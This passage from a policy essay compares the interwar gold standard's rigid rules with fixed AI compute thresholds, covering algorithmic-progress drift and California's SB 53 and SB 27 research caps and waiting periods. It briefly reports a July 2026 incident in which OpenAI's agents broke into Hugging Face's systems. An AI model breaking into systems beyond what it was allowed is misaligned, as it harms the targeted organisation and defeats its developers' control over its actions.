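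This method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if no country had left gold. The second method relaxes that assumption by comparing each of five early leavers with an artificial twin, an average of countries that had stayed, weighted so that its real interest rate tracked the actual country's before departure. Britain's twin was 72 per cent the Netherlands, 23 per cent Switzerland and 5 per cent Belgium. After departure, real rates fell in the actual countries but stayed high in the twins for at least a year. The third method used experiences of the 1920s to predict which countries would devalue, as Eichengreen and Sachs had suggested. It implied that a 30 per cent devaluation lowered the real rate by about 6 percentage points. All three methods concern interest rates and inflation, so the link from lower real rates to higher output rests on standard economics and the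 other studies.

Bouscasse (2021), in *Canst Thou Beggar Thy Neighbour?*, estimated the effect of devaluation on industrial production. He first compared countries that devalued in 1931 with countries that stayed on gold until 1936, and found that a 30 per cent devaluation raised production by 6 per cent over three years. But governments might have devalued in response to events that would have changed output anyway. He therefore collected newspaper reports of policy news, such as a devaluation or the fall of a cabinet that favoured easy money, and measured how far the forward exchange rate (the price agreed now for currency delivered later) moved around each one. These movements should reflect only what investors had not already guessed from the state of the economy. This method gave a rise of 14 per cent.

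He also points out that Eichengreen and Sachs could only show that Britain did better than France. Britain might have gained, or France might have lost as buyers switched to cheaper British goods. In the second case, the gap would overstate the harm done by gold. Eichengreen and Sachs had provisionally concluded that a single country's devaluation hurt other countries. Bouscasse finds that it did them little harm, because recovering countries also bought more from abroad. Mitchener and Wandschneider (2024), in *Currency Wars and Trade*, provide conflicting evidence on trade, estimating that a country's trade fell by more than 21 per cent after it devalued. Even so, Bouscasse's finding on output makes it harder to explain the recoveries as mere transfers from one country to another.

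### The belief that parity could not change

There is evidence that leaving gold helped, but governments waited to do it. To explain the delay, Eichengreen and Temin point to the mentality of the gold standard, which leaders reinforced by talking to one another.

On this view, the rule and its operators are hard to separate. Parity was so rigid in practice because the operators thought changing it was almost unthinkable, and markets expected them to think so.

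Some of the best evidence that the operators' choices mattered comes from countries where the formal constraint had weakened. Exchange controls reduced Germany's gold losses after July 1931, but its government kept the parity and went on pushing down wages and prices to make German goods competitive at that parity. The historian Knut Borchardt, whom Ellison and colleagues quote, wrote that Germans saw staying on gold as "a kind of bulwark against Hitler". Countries with exchange controls generally did not use their new freedom to expand credit. Ellison and colleagues also estimate that controls raised expected inflation much less than a devaluation did. In Germany, the lasting change in expectations came after Hitler took power in January 1933.

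Even countries that gave up parity were slow to expand their money supplies. According to Eichengreen, those that left the gold standard early were reluctant to buy bonds to do so, and in the countries that tied their currencies to the pound, the money supply hardly grew in 1932. He concludes that policymakers had to give up the gold standard's "ethos" as well as its institutions.

This attachment came from fear of another hyperinflation rather than from blind habit. Germany, Austria, Hungary and Poland had recently been through hyperinflation, and many people remembered the return to gold as the event that ended it. The fear may still have led officials to guard against rising prices in years when prices were falling by more than 10 per cent.

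### How much room the Federal Reserve had

Friedman and Schwartz put much more of the blame on the Federal Reserve. They hold that it could have stopped the collapse of the American money supply but failed to because it misunderstood the problem and lacked leadership. Temin disagreed in 1989, arguing that even the United States would have lost gold if it had loosened policy on its own, which would have forced it to tighten again. He thought the Federal Reserve's commitment to parity left it little choice but to let banks fail.

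The evidence on the start of the slump favours Friedman and Schwartz. The United States tightened monetary policy in 1928 partly for fear of losing gold to France, but perhaps more because of the stock market. Bernanke and James call the first contractions in the United States and France "largely self-inflicted wounds", since nothing outside either country forced it to deflate. Together they held close to 60 per cent of the world's monetary gold.

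Bernanke argues that before 1931, central banks' deliberate choices did much to shrink the amount of money per unit of gold, but that after Austria's largest bank failed in May 1931, money shrank in ways nobody had chosen. He compares the gold standard to a bank without deposit insurance, which can survive or fail with the same assets depending on what depositors believe. While people trusted the banks and the gold parities, they left their deposits alone and central banks were content with modest gold reserves, so a given stock of gold supported a lot of money. Once people expected trouble, the rush for cash and gold helped cause it.

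This makes it harder to say how much one central bank could have done on its own. An expansion might have calmed depositors by saving banks, or alarmed foreign investors by making a devaluation seem likelier. Bordo, Choudhri and Schwartz (1999), in *Was Expansionary Monetary Policy Feasible During the Great Contraction?*, argue that the gold standard constrained only small open economies with limited reserves. They used a model of a large economy to simulate Federal Reserve bond purchases in two periods, October 1930 to February 1931 and September 1931 to January 1932. They conclude that gold did not prevent the United States from using expansionary policy against bank panics and deflation. The result depends on how much the model assumes foreign investors feared devaluation, and that assumption is most doubtful for autumn 1931, just after Britain had left gold.

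### The bond purchases of 1932

The Federal Reserve tried an expansion in 1932, so economists can observe how investors reacted. After the Glass-Steagall Act of February 1932 ended the free gold problem, the Federal Reserve bought about $1 billion of government securities. (The better-known Glass-Steagall Act, which separated commercial from investment banking, followed in 1933.) VoxEU's *Comparing 1932 open market purchases and quantitative easing* puts the purchases at 2 per cent of the year's national product, roughly comparable in scale to the long-term government bonds the Federal Reserve bought in its first round of quantitative easing after the 2008 crisis.

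If Temin was right, purchases on this scale should have made investors expect a devaluation. Investors who expect the dollar to lose value will pay less now for dollars delivered in three months, so the forward exchange rate should fall below the current one. They will also want a higher interest rate on dollars than on a currency they trust. Hsieh and Romer (2006), in *Was the Federal Reserve Constrained by the Gold Standard*, checked both measures and found virtually no sign that the purchases led investors to expect a devaluation.

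The Federal Reserve nevertheless stopped buying bonds in the summer. The earlier version of the work, *Was the Federal Reserve Fettered?* (2001), reports that the Federal Reserve's records show little fear of an attack on the dollar. It attributes the halt to a mistaken idea of how monetary policy worked and to conflict among the twelve Reserve Banks. *Monetary Policy, Loan Liquidation, and Industrial Conflict* (1984) instead argues that the Federal Reserve stopped in order to protect the profits of private banks. Bond purchases tend to lower interest rates, which reduces what banks earn on new loans and securities. In neither explanation was gold the reason for stopping.

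Large purchases began within weeks of the Act, which is some evidence that the collateral rule had held them back. But officials stopped buying a few months later, even though the legal obstacle was gone.

This test is limited because the Federal Reserve announced nothing about its policy in 1932, so investors may have reacted less than they would have to an open commitment to raise prices. Calm markets in mid-1932 also do not prove that the same purchases would have been safe in October 1931, when investors were already exchanging dollars for gold. The case that the Federal Reserve had room to make them that month rests on its large reserves and on simulations.

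### Sterilisation and French gold

A central bank that gains gold normally pays for it with new money, which raises spending and prices at home. Sterilisation means gaining gold without letting the money supply grow, for example by selling bonds to take the new money out of circulation. Economists also use the word more loosely, for letting the money supply grow by much less than the gold would allow.

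From 1928 to 1930, the US monetary base shrank although the country's gold reserves grew. Each dollar of the Federal Reserve's reserves supported about 13 per cent less money in June 1930 than two years earlier.

France sterilised gold on a larger scale. In *Did France Cause the Great Depression?* (2010), Irwin found that France's share of world gold reserves rose from 7 to 27 per cent between 1927 and 1932, and that France sterilised most of the increase. He considers France somewhat more to blame than the United States for the worldwide deflation. His starting share is lower than Bernanke and James's 15 per cent for 1928 because he starts a year earlier and measures against the whole world rather than 24 countries.

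Gold came to France because the new parity probably made French goods cheap, real interest rates were high, and investors regarded the country as safe. A 1928 law also led the Bank of France to exchange its foreign currencies for gold. The bank issued francs for the gold it received, but the growing economy's demand for money rose faster than this supply, and wholesale prices fell by almost 11 per cent between January 1929 and January 1930.

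The effect on the rest of the world follows from the gold cover. Suppose 10 units of gold move to France from a country that is already at a gold cover of 40 per cent:

- The losing country has to reduce its money by 25 units.
- If France issues money only for the gold itself, its money grows by 10 units, and the two countries together have 15 units less than before.
- If France sterilises completely, its money does not grow, and the two countries together have 25 units less.
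- If France also keeps its gold at 40 per cent of its money, it issues 25 units, and the total does not change.

Gold only had to move, therefore, for the world to lose money. Nobody had to destroy or hide any of it.

One can describe French policy as either a rule or a choice. An anti-inflation law from the 1920s prohibited the Bank of France from buying government bonds to expand the money supply. But the French government could have changed that law, and Bernanke and James think deliberate policy also played a part. The law helped cause deflation abroad, and France felt little pressure to reconsider it while gold was still arriving.

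### Why only the losers had to adjust

If France and the United States had followed the rules of the game and expanded their money supplies, their prices would have risen, their imports would have grown, and some of the gold would have flowed back. Deflation in the countries losing gold could have been shorter and milder.

Only countries losing gold had to comply with the gold standard's rules. A country gaining gold could keep accumulating it, giving up only the interest it could have earned on other assets. Bernanke and James agree with Temin that this asymmetry was the system's most important structural flaw.

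The flaw explains how one set of rules could constrain some countries tightly and others hardly at all, and why a mistake by a country with plenty of gold did so much damage. Other central banks had to follow the Federal Reserve when it tightened in 1928, but they could not make it loosen again.

### Why gold did less harm before 1914

The gold standard operated for more than thirty years before the First World War without a major convertibility crisis. Parities were fixed then too, and countries losing gold were under more pressure than countries gaining it, so fixed parities cannot by themselves explain what happened in the 1930s.

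Part of the difference lay in who was gaining gold. The Bank of England, at the centre of the older system, was a private company that had to make a profit. Gold in its vaults earned nothing, so it had good reason not to accumulate much. It tried to avoid long inflows as well as long outflows, with help from other central banks, and it maintained convertibility with surprisingly small reserves. The central banks of the United States and France in the 1920s had little or no such incentive.

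Speculators' expectations had also changed. Before 1914, they usually expected a central bank to defend a weakening currency and other central banks to help. They bought the currency, hoping to profit when it recovered, and their buying helped it recover. Eichengreen, whose account Bernanke summarises, argues that this confidence faded after the war. Governments cooperated less, and the growing strength of organised labour made people doubt that a government would accept high unemployment to maintain parity. Speculators were then more likely to sell a weak currency, so a central bank needed more gold to hold the same parity.

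Some of the rules were also new. After the war, many countries, especially those with new central banks, began requiring gold reserves worth a set share of the notes issued. It also became more common for central banks to hold pounds or dollars in place of gold. This reduced the need for gold only until central banks feared a devaluation and sold those currencies.

These changes coincided with war debts, reparations and new borders, and economists cannot test how the period would have gone without one of them. The comparison still shows that a fixed parity could last for decades when surrounding institutions encouraged central banks to adjust in both directions and people expected the parity to survive.

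### What follows for the claim that rigidity did the damage

The claim that the rule itself deepened the Depression is strongest for countries short of gold. In the summer of 1931, Germany could not both keep its gold standard rules and rescue its banks, and even Bordo and his colleagues accept that the gold standard blocked recovery in small economies with limited reserves. A parity or gold cover requirement that adjusted to conditions would have given these countries' central banks more options.

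The claim that the gold standard's rules deepened the Depression is much weaker for the United States. If Friedman and Schwartz are right, the Federal Reserve already had the freedom that a more flexible rule would have given it. It used that freedom to tighten in 1928, and it abandoned an expansion in 1932 even though the expansion was not frightening investors. A looser gold cover would have done little to change either decision. Temin's view would partly support the claim for 1931, when the dollar was under pressure, but it does not explain why the Federal Reserve began tightening three years earlier.

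In Eichengreen and Temin's account, the law on parity was easier to amend than the convictions of the people who administered it. Anyone who accepts this should ask how officials would come to see changing the number in a rule as routine, and whether they would change it before events forced them to.

The French case suggests a different remedy, a maximum gold cover fixed as firmly as the minimum. This additional rule would have required France and the United States to create more money as gold arrived, and the countries losing gold would probably have had to deflate less.

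## Fixed compute thresholds when algorithms improve

When gold left a country, its gold cover requirement became harder to meet even though the legal percentage stayed the same. A compute threshold is also fixed in law, but algorithmic progress makes it easier for capable models to stay below the threshold. How much this matters depends on what the threshold is used for.

### Which thresholds are in force

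President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first working compute threshold, according to the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Developers had to report to the federal government on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in 2025. A draft federal law with bipartisan support would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but nobody had formally introduced it when Newsweek published *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* in December 2026.

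The other thresholds come from the European Union and American states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | Applies since August 2025 |
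| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, with further duties for developers with high revenue | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Published safety plans and incident reports from large developers | Enacted, due to apply from January 2027 |

None of these laws stops a developer from training a model above the threshold. Under SB 53, a developer that has trained one must publish a transparency report and tell the state about safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state risk assessments, according to the National Law Review. A developer is large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million to meet objections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025).

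The laws do not all count operations the same way. Most estimates of training compute cover only the final run in which a model learns to predict text. The EU counts everything that improves the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that thresholds will work only if regulators set clear accounting standards.

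### The drift formula

Researchers often describe algorithmic progress in terms of effective compute, the amount of compute that would have given the same result with the methods of some earlier date:

Effective compute = training compute × A^t

Here t is the number of years since that date, and A is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If A is 6, a capability that needed 6 × 10^26 operations at the start needs 10^26 after one year.

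The same formula gives the compute needed to match an older model. Suppose a model took 10^26 operations to train. Three years later, a developer could match it with:

10^26 ÷ 6^3 = 10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 operations

That is less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold and less than a two-hundredth of California's. The newer model would be as capable as the older one, but neither law's threshold would apply to it.

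The value of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods with a simple equation:

Capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The number k measures how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods. The average estimate of k was 0.168, based on families of models that Meta had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives A, which is about 6.

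By the same estimate, a developer that never increased its training compute would still gain about 0.3 points of capability a year. The most capable models gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. So a developer could stay just below a compute threshold indefinitely and still improve its models a little over half as fast as the frontier.

### How uncertain the estimate is

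Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for only three families of four models each. Two families imply that A is 4 or 5, and the third implies 20. If compute contributes less to capability, better methods must account for more of the improvement, so a small change in k changes A a lot. When statistical error is also included, A could be anywhere from 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not those were the most capable, they estimated A at about 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

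*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites older research that found slower progress. Better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, which makes A about 2.5. The table shows what these values imply for a model that originally took 10^26 operations.

| A | Where the value comes from | Compute needed after three years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
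|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowest value in Ho and colleagues' range | 10^26 | Never |
| 2.5 | Doubling every nine months | 6.3 × 10^24 | 30 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 9 | Their estimate from the best methods | 1.4 × 10^23 | 13 months |
| 50 | Highest value in their range | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe over three years, since progress that fast need not continue. But even if algorithms improve by a factor of between 2.5 and 9 each year, a legislator cannot tell whether a threshold will be ten times too high after one year or after two and a half.

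The formula also assumes that A is the same at every scale of training and in every year. Ho and colleagues did not have the data to check whether methods improve faster for large models than for small ones. They did find that the most capable models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, though more compute may explain part of the speedup. Progress after September 2024 was also slightly faster than the earlier trend, probably because of reasoning models, which they regard as a notable algorithmic improvement.

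The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 might mean that A has risen again, but other measures do not yet clearly confirm it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the models' measured capabilities have not accelerated as much, and that researchers disagree about why.

If A changes, its yearly values have to be multiplied together. Values of 3, 6 and 12 in successive years give 216, the same as three years at 6, but the timing differs. The threshold loses two thirds of its force in the first year and more than nine tenths of what remains in the third.

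This matters for whether a threshold is procyclical. If A is constant, the threshold loosens at a constant rate, so a legislature could in principle plan for the change. The threshold is procyclical only if A rises, because it then loosens fastest when capabilities are growing fastest. Even then, the effect on the surge may be small. A higher discount rate directly reduced spending, whereas a model that falls below SB 53's threshold only avoids some reporting. That speeds up AI progress only if the reporting would have slowed it down.

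### What Anthropic disclosed about its models

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less. This undercut the assumption that the newest models used so much compute that thresholds still caught the ones that mattered. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), citing a clarification on social media, reports that the figures include the later stages of training.

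A company that had trained only models like these would have no obligations under SB 53. Anthropic itself is probably still covered. Another user pointed out in reply to backslashN that "most" does not rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it may well cover many of the Claude models that California's does not.

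Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's models had usually been too high. This weakens a standard argument for thresholds, that outsiders can verify compute. An auditor with access to a developer's records probably can, but researchers outside the company were guessing, and their overestimates made the threshold look more effective than it was.

### Models leave the scope while developers enter it

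As algorithms improve, a model can reach the same capability with less compute and fall below a fixed threshold. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations this year takes about 1.7 × 10^25 next year. SB 53 places no duties on a developer for building the later model, even if that model can do exactly what worried legislators about the earlier one.

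The California Legislature (2025) wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

Growing budgets, by contrast, bring more developers into scope. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, as companies spent more and each dollar bought more operations. A developer that used 10^25 operations and increased its compute at that rate would reach 10^26 in 17 to 20 months. The frontier would have advanced by then too, so the developer might have to file reports on a fairly ordinary model.

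These changes affect different models and call for opposite corrections, so they do not cancel out. Legislators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models with a given capability, but raise it to spare companies well behind the frontier. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that, at least at Anthropic, compute per model has lately grown less than outsiders assumed, which somewhat strengthens the case for lowering the threshold.

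A California bill, AB 1, would reduce SB 53's threshold to 10^25, place independent evaluators inside the companies and strengthen enforcement (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026, about fifteen months after the legislature passed SB 53. If A is 6, a tenth of the compute is enough after fifteen months of progress, so the new threshold would roughly restore the old one's reach. But it would start to go out of date immediately, and after another fifteen months it would be as outdated as the one it replaced. A formula could make such corrections automatic, though someone would have to choose a value for A.

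### A fixed debt and a fixed allowance

An indebted American farmer in the Depression owed dollars, and a dollar bought about a third more in 1933 than in 1929.

A compute threshold counts operations, and algorithmic progress lets developers get more capability from each one. Operations therefore gain value, as the farmer's dollars did. But the farmer had to hand over a fixed number of dollars, whereas a developer may use a fixed number of operations before legal duties apply. Algorithmic progress therefore makes the developer's allowance more generous.

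| | A debt of 100 dollars | An allowance of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| What gives the unit more value | Falling prices | Better algorithms |
| How much more each unit buys | About a third more over four years | About six times as much after one year, if A is 6 |
| What happens to the fixed number | It becomes a heavier burden | It permits a more capable model |
| Who is worse off | The borrower, and the bank if the borrower cannot pay | Anyone relying on the law to cover such models |

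The dollar gained about 7 or 8 per cent a year in purchasing power during the worst American deflation of the century, which was enough to bankrupt farmers and banks. If A is 6, a computing operation achieves 500 per cent more each year, so a compute threshold can lose its original meaning before the legislature's next session.

The gold standard and fixed compute thresholds also differ in how soon people notice that the rule's effects have changed. Under the gold standard, farmers and bankers felt the growing weight of debt immediately and complained to their representatives. When better algorithms let a developer do more under the same compute threshold, the developer has no reason to complain, and the public may not know that a model is no longer covered. France is a better comparison here, because it felt little pressure to reconsider its gold policy as long as gold was arriving.

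An AI rule could resemble a debt if it set a minimum instead of a maximum. California's SB 27 would let a state office require developers to devote a minimum amount of compute to safety. If the office fixed that minimum as a number of operations, each improvement in algorithms would make the operations the developer gave up more valuable. The burden would still be lighter than the farmer's, because his income fell along with prices, while better algorithms do not reduce the number of operations a developer can afford. Safety researchers would presumably also get more out of each operation.

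### Why cheaper AI is not deflation

AI services have become much cheaper for a given level of quality, but this differs from deflation, which is a fall in the general price level. If AI services account for 1 per cent of spending and become 90 per cent cheaper while every other price stays the same, the general price level falls by only 0.9 per cent. A farmer can still sell his wheat for a dollar a bushel, so his debt is no harder to repay.

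The cause is different too. Prices fell in the 1930s because money and spending shrank, so sellers took in fewer dollars for goods that cost nearly as much to make as before. AI services get cheaper mostly because they take fewer resources to produce. A company that can produce an answer at a tenth of the old cost can charge a tenth of the old price without losing money on each sale. If customers then buy ten times as many answers, its revenue does not fall.

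Some companies could still end up in the farmer's position. A developer that borrowed heavily to build data centres owes a fixed number of dollars, and if competitors' better algorithms push prices down faster than its sales grow, the debt becomes harder to repay. That would be a problem for one industry and its lenders, as a glut of wheat is for farmers when other prices are steady, though it could spread if the lenders had lent enough.

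AI might eventually lower costs in so many industries that the general price level falls. Central banks no longer have to exchange money for gold, so they could respond by creating more of it, a remedy the Reichsbank lacked in 1931.

### The exemption in SB 27

SB 27 would exempt models below 10^25 operations from its research compute cap and waiting period. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, consider this exemption one of the bill's two main weaknesses.

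They argue that a developer could do its research with small, new models. While its latest large model was in the waiting period, the bill would let the developer use older large models that had finished theirs. But because of algorithmic progress, a new model just below 10^25 operations might be better than those older models, and the exemption would let the developer use it immediately. They think progress is probably already fast enough for this if the waiting period lasts several months, and they recommend removing or revising the exemption.

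The drift formula supports them only in part. It gives the size of the largest old model that a new one with 10^25 operations could match:

Size of the old model = 10^25 × A^t

Here t is the age of the old model in years. If A is 6, the new model matches a three-month-old model that took 1.6 × 10^25 operations, or a six-month-old model that took 2.4 × 10^25. It could not match a model that took 10^26 operations until that model was about fifteen months old. Even if A were 50, that model would have to be seven months old.

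The objection depends on how much compute the older models used. Kaplan's statement that many Claude models took considerably less than 10^26 makes the objection more plausible, since the small model has a smaller compute gap to close. The formula may also understate the danger. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers (distillation), and Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate. The small model also needs to be better only at AI research, and a developer could focus its training there.

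Companies also have a stronger incentive to stay below the threshold than they do under SB 53. A company has little reason to build a worse model just to avoid publishing a report, but much more if a small model lets it continue research that the law would otherwise delay.

Of all the thresholds in these laws and bills, this exemption comes closest to the gold standard's vicious circle. If developers used exempt models to find better algorithms, A would rise, and the next exempt models would be more capable and find further improvements. The rule would loosen because of the progress it was meant to slow. Nobody has yet observed this, because the bill is not law. Revising the exemption would break the circle, but under the gold standard a country could break it only by giving up its parity or its gold cover.

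### Thresholds as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* both recommend compute thresholds as a filter, and most defenders of thresholds do not claim that they measure danger. Regulators can apply a threshold before training begins, whereas a developer can test a model's capabilities only afterwards. Because large training runs cost millions of dollars, a threshold also exempts universities and small companies.

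Knowing early is useful because capabilities sometimes appear suddenly. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract, and the ability seemed to emerge at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from how tests are scored, since giving no credit for nearly correct answers makes gradual improvement look abrupt. If the jumps are real, they support having a threshold but make it hard to set, because nobody knows in advance how much compute will produce a dangerous ability.

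The main argument against fixed compute thresholds is that compute is becoming a less reliable measure of capability. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that more efficient training may make the thresholds less relevant to regulators' aims. Training after pretraining can also add a good deal of capability with relatively few operations. Radar Digital reports that three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Kaplan has several objections to using pretraining loss as the basis for a limit, but still calls it "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

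A filter can tolerate some error. If it catches too many models, developers do some unnecessary paperwork, and little more need happen once an examination shows that a model is harmless. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody then examines it at all. Algorithmic progress makes such misses more common, so it seems reasonable to set a filter lower than one would set a limit. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is safer than California's 10^26 in this respect, although if algorithms become six times as efficient each year (A = 6), the advantage is only fifteen months.

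Lowering a compute threshold cannot make up for duties that are too narrow. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI is one of the largest developers, so a threshold set too high was probably not the problem.

### Regulating developers instead of models

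Another proposal is to regulate large developers, whatever the size of their models. A company that spends billions of dollars on AI research remains large when its models become cheaper to train. The law could cover all its models together, including small ones and those it uses only internally, and regulators would not have to decide which operations belong to which model. Inflation would reduce the real value of a spending threshold by a few per cent a year, but this is far slower than the rate at which better algorithms increase what a fixed number of operations can achieve.

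Both California laws under discussion already rely partly on developers' revenue or spending. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. SB 27 would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. But Lifland and colleagues point out that SB 27 counts only research spending on models above 10^25. A developer could shift its research to smaller models and perhaps fall below $1 billion on paper, so the compute threshold would undermine a spending test meant to avoid its faults.

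Regulating developers does not help with small companies that catch up. If 4.6 × 10^23 operations eventually suffice to train a model that once took 10^26, many organisations with modest budgets could build one, and a test based on spending would miss them all. Large developers could also pass work to smaller firms. Lifland and colleagues worry that under SB 27 a startup could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without a waiting period, and that the large developer would then get the results.

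If only a few companies at the frontier can build dangerous models, a spending threshold identifies them more reliably than a compute threshold, and the number in the law can stay in place for years. If the danger lies in a particular capability, the law has to keep covering that capability as it becomes cheaper to build, and a fixed threshold of any kind will eventually fail to do so. A legislature could use a spending threshold for the developers it already knows about and a low compute threshold for the rest, but it would still have to keep lowering the compute threshold, and each reduction would bring in more developers with fewer resources to comply.

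## Caps on research compute and waiting periods when progress speeds up

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit research itself, whereas a compute threshold only decides which models a law covers. The bill would cap the share of computing that a developer may use for research and make developers wait before using a new model to help build the next one. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. The bill's sponsors are Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, and two organisations, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

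The cap is a ratio, like the gold cover, so it permits more research as a developer's business grows. The waiting period becomes more restrictive when progress speeds up, because its length is fixed and it takes up more of each development cycle as cycles get shorter.

### What SB 27 would limit

Both limits would begin on 1 April 2027 and apply only to developers that meet the bill's $1 billion spending test, which counts compute and staff pay. As Lifland and colleagues describe the bill, research compute includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research, but excludes serving customers.

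The waiting period would run from the developer's last change to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During that period, the developer could train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security. But it could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models. Each update would presumably start a new wait for the updated version.

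The bill leaves blank the size of the cap, the length of the wait, and part of the maximum fine. The maximum would be $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation and each day.

The legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, so legislators would have less than three months to fill in the blanks and pass the bill. Lifland and colleagues call this very fast by legislative standards but fear it may still be too late. One of them thinks AI is about as likely as not to match the best human AI researchers by May 2027, and the others expect it to do so later that year.

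### Amodei's 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's 14

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which SB 27 would probably cover, also wants a waiting period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but thinks developers need to slow down enough to steer the technology safely. His proposals include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models). Anthropic has done some of this for years, for instance by having models write code that filters training data, but Amodei is concerned about a future model that builds its own successor without any human involvement.

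Under his proposal, developers could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to enhance later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. He calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", in a passage quoted by Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. (A control rod slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.)

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment and objects that the company will not wait longer unless its competitors do too.

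| | SB 27 | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of wait | Blank | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days |
| Models covered | Those above 10^25 operations | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Each model that advances the frontier |
| Force | Law, if it passes | Law, if a legislature adopts it | Voluntary |

The words "significantly greater" create a loophole because a developer could release many small improvements, none of which is significant alone. SB 27 avoids this problem by covering every change to the weights, although its exemption for models below 10^25 operations opens another gap.

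### A cap ties research to everything else

If research may take at most a share c of all compute, the most a developer may use for research is:

Research = other use × c ÷ (1 − c)

A cap of 20 per cent limits research to a quarter of the compute used for everything else. The table shows this ratio for three possible caps. The 5 per cent cap is implicit in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that developers devote at least 70 per cent of compute to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety, leaving 5 per cent for anything else.

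| Units of compute in other use | Research allowed, 20% cap | Research allowed, 15% cap | Research allowed, 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 80 | 20 | 14.1 | 4.2 |
| 160 | 40 | 28.2 | 8.4 |

Under a cap of 20 per cent of total compute, a developer that uses 80 units for other work can use up to 20 for research. If it is at the cap and its other use falls to 60 units, it has to cut research to 15, but if its other use doubles to 160, it may double research to 40.

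A central bank at its minimum gold cover faced a stronger link of the same kind. If the minimum was 40 per cent, the bank had to cut money by two and a half units for each unit of gold it lost. A developer at a 20 per cent cap has to cut research compute by only a quarter of a unit for each unit of compute it loses from other uses. Countries also competed for a stock of gold that grew slowly, so one country's gain was mostly another's loss, whereas demand for AI can grow for every developer at once.

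That growth makes the cap procyclical. Better models attract more customers, which raises other use. The cap then allows the developer to do more research, which leads to better models. A developer could speed up this cycle by cutting prices or giving its service away.

In a downturn, the cap would work more like the gold standard. A developer that lost customers would have to cut research, its next model might be worse, and it might then lose more customers. Suppose two developers are both at a 20 per cent cap, and customers who use 20 units of compute move from one to the other. The first has to cut research by 5 units, and the second may add 5. If the second does not, total research falls, much as the world's money supply fell when France took in gold without issuing enough money. But people who want AI to advance more slowly would welcome this fall, so the harm would be mainly to competition.

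### Young companies and idle chips

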